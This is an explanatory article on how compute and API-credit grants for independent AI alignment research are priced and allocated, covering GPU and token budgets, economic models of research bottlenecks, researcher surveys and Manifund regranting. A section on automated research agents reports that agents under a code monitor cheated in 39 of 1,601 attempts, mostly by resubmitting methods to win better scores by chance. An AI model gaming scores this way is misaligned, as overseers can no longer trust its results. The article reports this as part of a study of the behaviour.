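# Compute and API-credit grants for independent AI alignment research: how they are allocated and what they change

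## What outside alignment researchers spend compute money on

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Much of it consists of experiments in which researchers give existing models tasks, retrain them or examine their inner workings. AI companies pay for the computing power their own researchers use in these experiments. Outside researchers get much of the money for it from donors, foundations, governments and the AI companies themselves, as compute grants and API-credit grants.

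External researchers do alignment research outside the companies that build frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Some hold university posts, some work for nonprofits and some work alone. OpenAI acknowledges in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, its announcement of a grant to outsiders, that work that depends on frontier models and large amounts of compute is often difficult for independent researchers.

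Outside alignment researchers spend their computing budgets mainly on compute and API credits. Compute is processing time on GPUs, the chips on which developers train and run AI models. A researcher can buy GPUs, rent them by the hour or queue for the ones a university owns. API credits are prepaid or donated usage of a company's models over the internet. An API (application programming interface) lets a researcher's program send text to a model on the company's machines and get text back. The company charges by the token, a fragment of text that averages about four characters in English.

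### Which experiments need GPUs and which need credits

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a commercial chatbot abandons correct answers to please its users. She writes a set of factual questions and asks the model each one in several versions. In one version the user offers no opinion, in another the user suggests a wrong answer, and in a third the user claims to be an expert and suggests the same wrong answer. She compares how often the model answers correctly in each version. For this she needs API credits and an ordinary laptop, but not a GPU, because the model runs on the company's GPUs.

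Fine-tuning a model means training it further on a chosen set of examples, which changes its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A researcher might fine-tune a model on a few thousand samples of computer code with security holes, then ask it unrelated questions to see whether it also behaves badly outside coding. The researcher would normally use an open-weight model, whose parameters anybody can download, inspect and retrain, and would need GPUs to do the training. Some companies have also sold fine-tuning through their APIs, but the customer doesn't receive the retrained parameters.

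Work on a model's internals also needs an open-weight model. As a model reads a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A researcher can record the activations for a thousand true statements and a thousand false ones, then train a simple classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier succeeds on statements it wasn't trained on, the activations contain some information about truth. The researcher can then alter the activations along the direction the classifier found and check whether the model's answers change. Commercial APIs return text but not activations, so API credits can't pay for this experiment on a closed model.

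The two items overlap a little, since some cloud firms run open-weight models on their own GPUs and charge for the output by the token. A researcher who only wants to query an open-weight model can therefore use credits too, but retraining the model or examining its internals requires GPUs.

The best figures to hand on how common each kind of work is cover academic AI research in general, not alignment. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions in April 2024. Between 70 and 80 per cent used GPUs for jobs such as fine-tuning, running models and training small ones, and 57 per cent used them to analyse models. Only 17 per cent trained models of under a billion parameters from scratch. The typical respondent could use one to eight GPUs for days at a time, and 85 per cent had no budget for renting more from a cloud provider. These percentages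 are rough because the sample is small and the survey reached people by word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels.

### The price of one API study

The chatbot study's budget is easy to work out because each item can be calculated by multiplying. Suppose the researcher tests 2,000 questions under 5 conditions. The model's answers vary between attempts, so she samples each combination 20 times, which takes 2,000 × 5 × 20 = 200,000 API calls. Each call might send 1,000 tokens (instructions, a short conversation, and the question) and return 500.

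The study then uses 200 million input tokens and 100 million output tokens. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 has cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens since September 2026, and the company's *Pricing* still listed those prices after its November releases. The input costs $800 and the output $2,000, for a total of $2,800.

The researcher can reduce her API costs by using a cheaper model, taking fewer samples or, if she can wait, submitting the calls as a batch. Anthropic charges half price for batches but may take longer to return the results.

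| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | 20 samples | 20 samples, as a batch | 5 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $5,600 | $2,800 | $1,400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $2,800 | $1,400 | $700 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $1,400 | $700 | $350 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $70 | $35 | $17.50 |

The same experiment costs 80 times as much on the most expensive of these models as on the cheapest. But a researcher who wants to know whether the strongest available system flatters its users can't find out by testing Haiku. She can use Haiku to find the bugs in her code and the ambiguities in her questions for $70 or less, then pay to run the experiment on Opus once.

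How many samples she needs depends on what she wants to measure. If a model answers a question correctly with probability *p*, the share of correct answers in *n* samples has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a single question, that is at most 11 percentage points with 20 samples and 22 points with 5, so neither gives a precise estimate. In the average over all 2,000 questions, the standard error from this randomness is at most a quarter of a point with 20 samples and half a point with 5. A researcher who only needs the average in each condition can therefore take 5 samples, save $2,100 and lose very little precision. Taking only 5 is a bigger problem for a researcher looking for rare behaviour. If a model does something alarming in 1 per cent of its responses to a particular prompt, 20 samples have an 18 per cent chance of catching it at least once, and 5 samples have a 5 per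 cent chance.

Long outputs and grading can raise the bill. Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens on all four models, so a model that reasons at length before it answers is expensive to study. With 5,000 output tokens a call instead of 500, the Opus budget rises from $2,800 to $20,800. Free-text answers also need grading, which researchers often give to a second model. If that model reads 1,500 tokens and writes 50 for each answer, grading adds $35 with Haiku or $1,400 with Opus.

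Storing repeated text makes long prompts much less expensive. Putting the same 20,000-token document in front of every question would add $16,000 of input on Opus 5.5 at the normal price. Anthropic lets customers store the document and, for this model, charges a twentieth of that price each time it is reused. This lowers the added cost to about $800, plus ten cents each time the document has to be stored.

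Per-token prices can mislead when comparing model generations because, according to an earlier edition of Anthropic's *Pricing*, Claude models from version 4.7 on split the same text into roughly 30 per cent more tokens than older ones. If the study had used the token counts above on Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $3 and $15 per million input and output tokens, it would have cost $2,100. Sonnet 5.5's listed prices are a third lower, but processing the same text would cost about $1,820, only 13 per cent less.

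Very small grants exist because some studies need only sums of this size. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs courses on AI safety, made 77 quick grants totaling a little over $50,000, an average of about $650. Most went on compute and API credits, typically a few hundred dollars for someone testing models, training small ones or repeating a published study. A few hundred dollars covers the chatbot study on Sonnet with 5 samples, but not the full version on Opus.

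### The price of GPU time

GPU budgets use a different unit, the GPU-hour, which is one chip running for one hour. The researcher who fine-tunes a model on insecure code might choose an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, prepare five versions of the training data, and train on each version three times to check that a result isn't due to random starting conditions. If each of the 15 runs takes six hours on one Nvidia H100, a common data-centre GPU, and he sets aside another 30 hours for testing, he needs 120 GPU-hours.

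In December 2026, Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing* listed the H100 at $4.39 an hour for the faster version (SXM) and $2.89 for the slower one (PCIe). The project would cost $527 or $347, assuming it takes equally long on both. In October, *AI cloud pricing* from Lambda, another rental firm, listed the same two versions at $4.29 and $3.29. List prices overstate what large customers pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave a median advertised rate of $3.53 for mid-October, compared with $2.74 in actual transactions. A lone researcher should probably budget for the advertised rate.

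Memory often matters more than speed. A model's parameters usually take up two bytes each, so an 8-billion-parameter model needs 16 gigabytes and fits easily on an H100, which has 80. Retraining every parameter by the usual method takes about 16 bytes each, or 128 gigabytes, which is too much for one H100. Researchers avoid this by freezing the original parameters and training a small number of extra ones. A 70-billion-parameter model needs 140 gigabytes just to run, so it requires at least two H100s, and the same set of experiments might take ten times the GPU-hours, which would cost about $5,270 at Runpod's higher rate.

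Training even a small model from scratch costs thousands of dollars. Khandelwal and colleagues found that four A100 GPUs could reproduce Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, in 18 days. That is 1,728 GPU-hours, or about $3,600 at the lower of Runpod's two A100 rates.

Rented GPUs also cost money while idle. API customers pay for the tokens they use, but the charges for a rented machine continue until somebody switches it off. Leaving eight H100s on for a 60-hour weekend costs more than $2,100.

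API prices fell in 2026 while GPU rents rose. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November at a price 20 per cent lower than its predecessor's, according to Infostart's *Még egy nagyot gurított az Anthropic a tőzsdei megmérettetése előtt* (2026), which cut the cost of running the chatbot study on that line of models from $7,000 to $5,600. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that H100 rents had risen 35 per cent since January, based on figures published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Measures of rental prices disagree, so the exact figure should be treated with some caution, but a researcher who wrote a GPU budget in January and received the money in autumn could have bought fewer hours than planned.

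### How the support reaches the researcher

Funders give either cash or in-kind support, which is GPU time or API credits. Researchers can spend cash on GPUs from whichever provider is cheapest, API credits from any company, or their own rent. In-kind support saves them the trouble of buying, but they can only use what the funder has to give.

Individual donors seldom have the time or technical knowledge to compare research proposals, so some give money to a charity that runs a regranting scheme, such as the American organisation Manifund. The charity assigns a budget to a regrantor, an individual expert who decides which projects receive it. If the regrantor likes the chatbot study, she recommends a grant of $2,800. Because tax rules generally favour gifts to charities and the researcher is a private individual, the grant goes through a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives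 and pays out money for a project that is not itself a charity. The sponsor checks that the purpose qualifies, keeps the accounts and usually retains a percentage. The same organisation can run the regranting scheme and act as the sponsor. The researcher receives cash and buys her own credits.

Foundations employ their own grantmakers and tend to make larger grants, often to universities. The university signs the agreement and takes a share for overheads, and the professor who applied spends the rest on students, credits and equipment. Buying equipment makes more sense for a university laboratory than for someone working alone. Khandelwal and colleagues calculated in 2024 that a machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to own, against about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon's cloud service for five years. Owning is cheaper for a laboratory that will keep the machine busy for all five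 years, but renting is far cheaper for a project of 120 GPU-hours.

Governments fund alignment research much as they fund other science, by inviting proposals and having experts review them. The Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute, typically pays £50,000 to £1 million per project and can also provide access to compute.

AI companies can give researchers credits to use the models they sell. A researcher applies to the company's credit scheme and, if accepted, receives a balance in her account. No fiscal sponsor or university is involved and there is no overhead to pay, but the credits work only on that company's models, and the company decides who gets them. Companies also give cash through schemes run by others. OpenAI, for example, has committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project and says its money has no influence on the fund's selection process.

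## When compute is what holds research back

A compute grant raises a research group's output only if somebody in the group has the time and skill to use it. Economists use the term "binding constraint" for the input that would raise output most if it were increased while the others stayed fixed. In an alignment research group, this might be compute, researchers, supervisors or data. If the group is short of supervisors, a donor who pays for GPU time may get no additional research.

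### A model of a small research group

Suppose a paper takes six months of a supervised researcher's time and 20 experiments at $500 each, about the price of the study of insecure code. If neither input can replace the other, the number of papers the group finishes in a year is

papers = min(*M*/6, *E*/20)

where *M* is the number of supervised researcher-months and *E* is the number of experiments the group can afford.

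A group with one full-time researcher has 12 supervised months, enough for two papers. With $10,000 for compute, it can run 20 experiments and finish one paper. Another $10,000 pays for 20 more experiments and yields a second paper. But if the group already had $20,000, another $10,000 would yield no more papers because the researcher has no time left. If her supervisor can oversee only half of her work, the group has 6 supervised months, enough for one paper, and even the second $10,000 doesn't yield another.

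In practice, research groups can partly make up for a shortage of compute with researchers' time and skill. A researcher short of GPU time can choose her experiments more carefully, test ideas on a smaller model first or spend a few weeks making her code faster. Khandelwal and colleagues' 18-day estimate for training Pythia-1B assumes the best combination of efficiency techniques. With default settings, the estimate rises to 41 days, so a group that includes someone who knows those techniques needs less than half as much GPU time.

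Economists often describe this kind of partial replacement with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Let *C* be the number of papers the group's compute could support (*E*/20) and *L* the number its labour could support (*M*/6). Giving the two equal weight,

papers = (½*C*^*r* + ½*L*^*r*)^(1/*r*), where *r* = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity σ measures how easily one input replaces the other. If labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute, a group that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ per cent. As σ approaches zero, the formula approaches the minimum above. The table shows how many extra papers a year the group with 12 supervised months would produce with another $10,000 of compute. Fractions of a paper are averages over several years.

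| Compute budget before the extra $10,000 | No substitution (σ = 0) | Some substitution (σ = 0.5) | Easy substitution (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| $20,000 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| $40,000 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.42 |

If compute can substitute for supervised research time even slightly, extra compute always helps, though it helps less as the compute budget grows. A donor also needs to know what the same money would do elsewhere. Suppose one more supervised month costs $10,000. For the group that already has $40,000 of compute, that month adds 0.17 papers if the two inputs can't replace each other, while another $10,000 of compute adds none. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, the month adds 0.14 papers and the compute adds 0.19. Compute can be the better purchase even for a group that seems to have plenty, because people are expensive compared with experiments.

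The closest estimates of σ are for AI companies. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on staff, wages and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they measured compute as raw processing, they estimated σ at 2.58, which means compute and labour replace each other easily. The estimate fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when they instead measured compute as the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the scale of its largest models.

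The two estimates differ because processing became much cheaper relative to wages, while the largest models grew so fast that each experiment near their scale became more expensive. The data are weak. They include only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu assumed that research always used a third as much compute as training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. They also studied how companies improve their algorithms, which isn't alignment research. Still, the same difference probably exists outside the companies. A researcher can often make up for a small budget with careful design when studying an 8-billion-parameter model, but has fewer ways to do so when studying how the strongest agents behave over long tasks.

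### What surveys of AI researchers found

For *Resource Democratization*, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers whether compute held them back. They ran most of the survey in June 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They collected the email addresses of 27,172 people at American institutions who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, and added 3,894 industry researchers found through LinkedIn. They received 410 complete and 123 partial responses, from less than 2 per cent of the addresses. Two-thirds of those who completed the survey worked in academia.

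Respondents were more concerned about talent than compute. Ninety per cent rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, compared with 52 per cent for large amounts of compute and 51 per cent for unique data. These ratings don't show which input was scarce, since a researcher can consider skill essential and have plenty of it. Gelles and colleagues came closer to identifying a binding constraint when they asked what respondents would spend money on first if the budget of their current or latest project doubled. Fifty-two per cent would have hired researchers, programmers or engineers, and about a fifth would have bought compute.

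Compute shortages changed projects more often than they prevented them. Over the previous two years, 76 per cent of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project because they lacked compute, but 43 per cent had never rejected one for that reason. Respondents rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute.

Heavy users of compute were the exception. They worried more about getting enough of it in future and more often changed their plans because they couldn't get enough. The heaviest users in academia worried most. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that ran the survey, concluded that governments shouldn't treat compute as an all-purpose way to promote AI research. It also warned that providing large-scale compute could widen existing inequalities. Heavy users have the most reason to apply for it and already know how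 to use it.

The April 2024 survey by Khandelwal and colleagues gives a gloomier picture. Eighty-five per cent of respondents had no budget for cloud computing, and 66 per cent rated their satisfaction with their institution's GPUs at 3 out of 5 or lower. Forty-one per cent couldn't run one job across several machines on their institution's cluster, and one respondent sometimes waited two or three days for GPUs. Resources also varied widely. A professor at an American liberal arts college had four desktop GPUs, while a respondent in Switzerland expected the country's universities to share a cluster of 10,000 H100s.

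These results conflict with the 2022 survey less than they seem to. A professor can be unhappy with her university's cluster and still spend her next $50,000 on a research engineer. Khandelwal and colleagues asked about compute but not about what else respondents lacked. Their survey about GPU shortages also spread by word of mouth, so it probably attracted people who had experienced them.

In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) sorted 650 notable models by the compute used to train them, relative to other models of the same time. Academic laboratories built about 65 per cent of the models in the top quarter in the early 2010s, but only about 10 per cent in the early 2020s. In 2,333 papers from the 2021 NeurIPS conference, a leading machine learning conference, teams with authors from industry reported using hardware about five times as powerful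 as other teams did.

All three studies describe conditions that have since changed. In 2021, academics who couldn't train a large language model often studied BERT, a small one that Google had released. Researchers can now download models with 70 billion parameters or more and rent H100s by the hour. In April 2024, only 10 per cent of respondents could use H100s. Alignment researchers seldom need to train a large model from scratch, so the gap in training compute affects them less than these figures might suggest. But the surveys largely predate experiments in which an AI agent works for hours on each task and the researcher pays for every token.

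### Researchers choose questions they can afford

A common reply to the 2022 survey results is that researchers adapt. *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (AIhub, 2024), by two of the researchers behind the survey, suggests that academics with little compute had already moved into subfields and projects that needed little, which is why these academics were less worried than policymakers expected. More compute might still allow them to solve problems they can't solve now.

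Suppose a researcher has $5,000. She wants to test frontier agents, which would cost $40,000, but she can't afford to, so she spends $4,000 studying a small open-weight model instead. She thinks the larger study would be three times as valuable. If a surveyor asks whether a lack of compute has made her reject or abandon a project in the past two years, she may honestly answer no, because she never planned the larger study. If a donor then gives her $10,000, she still can't afford it, so her research stays the same and compute appears not to have been the problem, even though a $35,000 grant would have changed what she studied.

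Grant size therefore matters. In the model of the small research group, all papers are alike, so the effect of each extra dollar falls smoothly and gradually. But if some questions have a high minimum cost, several small grants may make no progress on them, even when one large grant would have made a lot.

Besiroglu and colleagues found some evidence that academics adapt to limited compute. Across the 25 largest subfields of machine learning between 2012 and 2021, a 10 per cent rise in compute-related terms in a topic's abstracts was associated with a 1.73 per cent fall in the share of papers written by academics alone. The number of NeurIPS papers studying BERT and its relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. The fall in the academic share is consistent with academics leaving topics they couldn't afford, but companies may also have moved into those topics because the work was profitable,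 which would lower the share even if no academics left.

Researchers who adapt to limited compute don't always lose much by it. One respondent to the 2022 survey deliberately chose projects that didn't depend on compute and wrote that "there are several lifetimes worth of projects in these areas". If a question that needs little compute is nearly as good as one that needs a lot, the researcher gives up little by choosing it. The surveys don't show how much researchers give up, because they recorded what respondents did with the resources they had. Finding out requires comparing similar researchers with different amounts of compute, which researchers have tried to do in studies relating GPUs to citations.

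### Compute and supervision in alignment research

Evidence specific to alignment is thinner. *Alignment researchers, how useful is extra compute for you?*, a post on a forum for alignment researchers, asked readers to fill in a form about how much more compute would help them. It was meant to find out whether there was enough demand for an organisation, independent of any university, that would run a GPU cluster for academic alignment groups and independent researchers. A member of EleutherAI, the group that trained Pythia, replied by offering compute to alignment researchers who were short of it. The post shows that its author suspected a shortage, but not how many researchers faced one.

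The post also described researchers spending many hours applying for compute, maintaining small sets of servers and reinstalling their software each time they changed machines. A simple split between compute and labour misses this lost research time. If a researcher spends one month in six on such work, compute that arrives in working order, with somebody to maintain it, gives her that month back. It can therefore help even a group whose main shortage is labour. Cloud vouchers that each require a separate application and setup would help much less.

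People who hire alignment researchers are more worried about supervision than about compute. MATS Research runs a mentored programme for junior AI safety researchers. Such programmes give each researcher a supervisor, a stipend and usually a compute budget for a fixed term. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They came from AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks, government bodies and funding organisations, and most of the interviews concerned technical work.

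MATS Research concluded that a shortage of senior people who could supervise others was a major bottleneck for technical organisations. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the mentoring gets worse, even if there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore prefer people who need little supervision, and they rely heavily on recommendations from colleagues they trust. They found research taste, which includes choosing promising questions and deciding how large a project should be, the hardest skill to develop in juniors.

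In the model, these organisations have money for salaries and experiments but can't raise *M*, because unsupervised months don't count towards it. Another $10,000 of credits would do little for them. The money might do more if it freed a supervisor from some administration or paid an experienced researcher to supervise part-time.

These interviews are weaker evidence about independent researchers. MATS Research describes its report as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. The interviewers set out to learn about hiring and skills, so they were likely to hear about shortages of people. Most of the people they spoke to lead teams or hire for organisations that already have some resources. MATS Research also has an interest in the conclusion, since it trains junior researchers and asked for donations in the same post. A capable researcher working alone, with no employer or university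 cluster, might give a different answer. A 2023 request for urgent API credits shows that a single project can run short of compute even if the field's main shortage is people.

### AI agents that do research work

In the model so far, only people do research. AI agents can now do some of it too, and they run on compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore distinguishes experimental compute, which runs the experiments, from inference compute, which runs the AI systems doing the research. An outside researcher might use GPU-hours for experimental compute and API credits for inference compute.

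*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, tested how well AI agents could do one kind of alignment research. The researchers chose ten known alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. For each failure, they picked a small open-weight model and had agents look for ways to retrain it so that it failed less often.

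Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, then wrote a short paper proposing a training method. A monitoring model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one H200 GPU. A separate program scored the result, and the agent used the score to decide what to try next.

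Each score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method had closed, averaged over three to five tests. The researchers rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers chose for further testing continued to work on models up to 4.7 times as large.

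For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. Each spent up to eight hours developing an idea, which the team then implemented and tested. The participants' 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it. Giving agents a human idea as a starting point didn't improve their results.

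The comparison favoured the agents in several ways:

- The agents could test a method, see its score and revise it, whereas the human researchers had one attempt and no feedback.
- The reported score was the highest of roughly 150 methods. Scores contain random error, and picking the highest of many tends to pick a lucky one.
- A method that failed to improve even one of the tests received an overall score of zero, which is harsh on ideas their inventors couldn't try out. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the checks on general ability scored above zero.
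- The participants may not have been the strongest alignment researchers, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers at leading AI companies might have had more time, resources and motivation.

The choice of comparison also affects how large the agents' advantage looks. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85 per cent of the gap, while six human proposals averaged 20 per cent. But Anthropic's summary of the study reports that the agents' best method for deception was only 20 per cent better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues suggest dividing the work rather than treating the result as a direct contest, with people choosing or building the tests, agents searching for promising methods, and people refining what the agents find.

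The cost figures matter more to a funder than the contest does. Chen and colleagues put an agent's API usage at roughly $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. Five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost $960. Training 150 models for half an hour each takes 75 GPU-hours, or about $330 at Runpod's higher H100 rate, though an H200 may cost more. The total is about $1,290 for roughly 150 tested methods, not counting the literature review or the scoring. One human researcher cost $1,200 for eight hours and produced one or two untested ideas. Because the team has released its code, an outside researcher with credits and access to a GPU could run a similar search.

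In an earlier experiment, nine agents did 800 hours of research for about $18,000, or $22 an hour, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026). The hourly cost was higher because it included training. The agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's guidance. Two human researchers had spent a week on the problem and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could achieve, while the agents closed 97 per cent. But when Anthropic tried the agents' best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems, it found no statistically significant improvement.

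Prices like these change the calculation for the research group with 12 supervised months and $20,000 of compute. Another $10,000 of compute yielded nothing because the researcher had no time left. If agents can do her work at the same speed for $4 an hour, six months of work at 160 hours a month would cost $3,840. The experiments for a third paper would still cost $10,000, so the paper would need $13,840 of compute and no extra staff. The additional $10,000 would then pay for about 0.7 of a paper.

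That assumes nobody has to check the agents' work. If every four months of agent work took a person one month to check, the group's 12 supervised months could cover at most 48 agent-months, enough for eight papers, however much compute it had. Supervision would still limit output, but at a much higher level. The real ratio will vary with the task. Agents do well when a test quickly shows whether a method worked, and Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to open-ended research, where errors are hard to spot. Even with clear tests and automatic monitors, they found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a better score by chance.

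Agents may therefore make good supervisors more valuable. The people MATS Research interviewed said senior engineers got far more out of AI tools than junior ones, who often accepted badly designed code without noticing. They expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years and demand for research taste and judgement to rise. API credits can now pay for something close to a team of assistants for an experienced researcher working alone, but a beginner with the same credits may not be able to tell which of the assistants' results are wrong.

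### Cheaper tokens and more expensive evaluations

The price per token of leading models has fallen sharply. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, compared with $4 and $20 for Opus 5.5. Newer models split the same text into more tokens, but processing it still costs about 65 per cent less. Studies that involve asking a model short questions have therefore become much more affordable.

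Evaluations of agents have become more expensive because each test uses far more tokens. An agent might browse websites, write programs and correct its own mistakes for hours before it produces one result. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives examples. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compares agents under the same conditions, spent about $40,000 to test nine models on nine sets of tasks. Testing one agent on PaperBench, where it must reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, cost about $9,500, including $1,320 for grading.

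Researchers have found it hard to make these agent tests cheaper. With ordinary question-and-answer tests, they can often drop most of the questions and still rank the models correctly. One team reduced a test from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2 per cent. The best comparable method for agents, which keeps only tasks of medium difficulty, reduces the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5. When the agent has to train models as part of the test, there is no general way to cut the cost.

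Repeating the tests multiplies the cost. In one case, an agent succeeded on 60 per cent of tasks in a single attempt, but on only 25 per cent when it had to get the same task right eight times in a row. Alignment researchers often care about this kind of inconsistency, because an agent that behaves well in most runs may still do something dangerous in one of them. Running the whole leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000. A researcher who moves from one run on Opus 4.1 to eight runs of the same tasks on Opus 5.5 would pay nearly three times as much, despite Opus 5.5's lower price.

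A small budget can also produce a wrong answer. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that raising an agent's compute limit changes how capable it appears and which tasks it can solve. A researcher who stops each attempt early to save money may conclude that an agent can't carry out a harmful task when it only needed more time. She could publish the study and tell a surveyor that she had never rejected a project for lack of compute, even though the shortage had determined her result.

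## How regranting works, and the arguments for and against it

A donor who wants to support alignment research rarely knows which groups are short of compute and which are short of supervision. In regranting, the donor lets a regrantor, an expert who might know, decide how to grant the money. Most regrantors have other jobs, often in AI safety, and make grants in their spare time.

A foundation that runs its own programme pays staff to find and compare projects. In an open call, anyone may apply by a deadline, and staff or outside reviewers rank the applications. In a lottery, the funder checks applications for eligibility and draws the winners at random, which avoids the work of ranking but makes no use of what people know about the applicants. A regrantor relies on that knowledge and doesn't have to wait for an application. She can ask a researcher what he would do with another 500 GPU-hours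 and offer to pay for them.

### The FTX scheme and its successor

Regranting became prominent in this field through the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022) offered a first group of 21 people budgets typically ranging from $250,000 to a few million dollars. By April the fund had recruited more than 100 regrantors, some with budgets as small as $100,000, and had set aside over $100 million for a six-month trial. Its staff screened each recommendation for possible harm and conflicts of interest, usually within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grants, and paid them extra if it later backed a project they had started.

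Besides regranting, the FTX Future Fund ran an open call and let its staff choose projects. It reported results for all three in a June update (FTX Future Fund, 2022).

| Route | Grants and investments | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | $185,000 |
| Open call | 69 | $27 million | $390,000 |
| Chosen by staff | 25 | $73 million | $2.9 million |

Sixty of the regrants, worth $11 million, went to work on AI. One paid a researcher $42,600 for salary and compute. The fund was most excited about regranting, partly because each dollar granted took less than half as much staff time as in the open call, which had drawn over 1,700 applications. That comparison overstates how much time regranting saves, since it seems to count only the fund's own staff time and not the regrantors' hours.

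FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. The fund's staff resigned, warning that they probably couldn't honour many of the grants they had promised. The bankruptcy was unrelated to how regrantors chose projects, but it ended a useful experiment. The fund had partly randomised who received a budget and who could only recommend grants, and it had planned a systematic review for the autumn. Comparing the two groups a few years later might have shown whether giving people their own budgets leads to better grants.

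Manifund adopted the model in 2023. Its founder, Austin Chen, came from Manifold Markets, a forecasting company that had received a $1 million investment through the FTX scheme. Manifund began with $1.5 million from an anonymous donor and 14 regrantors with budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 each. It published every grant, whereas the FTX fund had kept its list of regrantors private. Manifund also didn't pay its regrantors; Chen suspected that the FTX payments had created bad incentives.

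### How a grant moves through Manifund

Manifund first chooses regrantors. In 2025 it looked for people with good judgement about projects and researchers, enough time to look for grants to make, and knowledge of places or subjects that other funders cover poorly. It preferred those without easy access to other funding. The first ten it announced that year included researchers at Google DeepMind, the evaluation organisations METR and Apollo Research, and the AI Futures Project. Each received a budget of at least $100,000. Donors could support the whole group, add to one regrantor's budget or nominate their own regrantor. Manifund asked large donors for an extra 5 per cent towards its running costs.

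A researcher who wants money posts a proposal on Manifund's website, either unprompted or at a regrantor's request. If a regrantor likes it, she commits part of her budget and explains why on the project's page, where other regrantors and the public can comment or add money. Manifund then checks that the grant is legal and fits its charitable purpose. It can veto any grant but says it will "strongly defer to regrantors' judgement". The researcher can withdraw the money once he has signed a grant agreement. If the project is urgent, the money can reach his bank account less than a week after the regrantor's recommendation.

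Manifund's page for each grant shows who gave the money, who received it, how much, what for, and the regrantor's reasons. Manifund advises people with sensitive projects to apply elsewhere. This openness has a drawback for grantees, because a future employer who searches for their name may find a request for living costs. It also exposes regrantors to flattery. When readers of the FTX fund's update asked for a list of its regrantors, others replied that applicants would overwhelm the regrantors and every conversation at a social event might turn into a pitch. Gavin Leech, who later became a Manifund regrantor, thought that privacy also carried risks, such as nepotism and too little accountability, but smaller ones.

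### How much of the money pays for experiments

Manifund's *Where regrantors give* reports that regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million to 201 projects by July 2026. In the 2025 cycle, which ran from April 2025 to June 2026, they made 146 grants worth $2.0 million. Half of these were for about $6,000 or less, but the ten largest accounted for 43 per cent of the money.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that about 167 projects received $7.05 million through Manifund as a whole between January and the start of November. That includes money from donors who use the website outside the regranting programme, such as the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which gave $2.77 million. The regranting total has probably grown since July, but these figures don't show by how much.

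Manifund doesn't record how much of each grant is spent on compute, but the titles of the 146 grants allow a rough estimate of how much funding supports work that needs it. In the table, "named experiments" are projects whose titles describe training, testing or examining AI models, such as *Mitigating Reward Hacking Through RL Training Interventions*. The second group contains software for evaluating models or studying their internals, and three organisations whose work involves running models: Lyptus Research, Transluce and AI Digest.

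| Use | Grants | Amount | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named experiments | 24 | $167,000 | 8% |
| Research software and groups that run models | 22 | $382,000 | 19% |
| Everything else | 100 | $1,434,000 | 72% |

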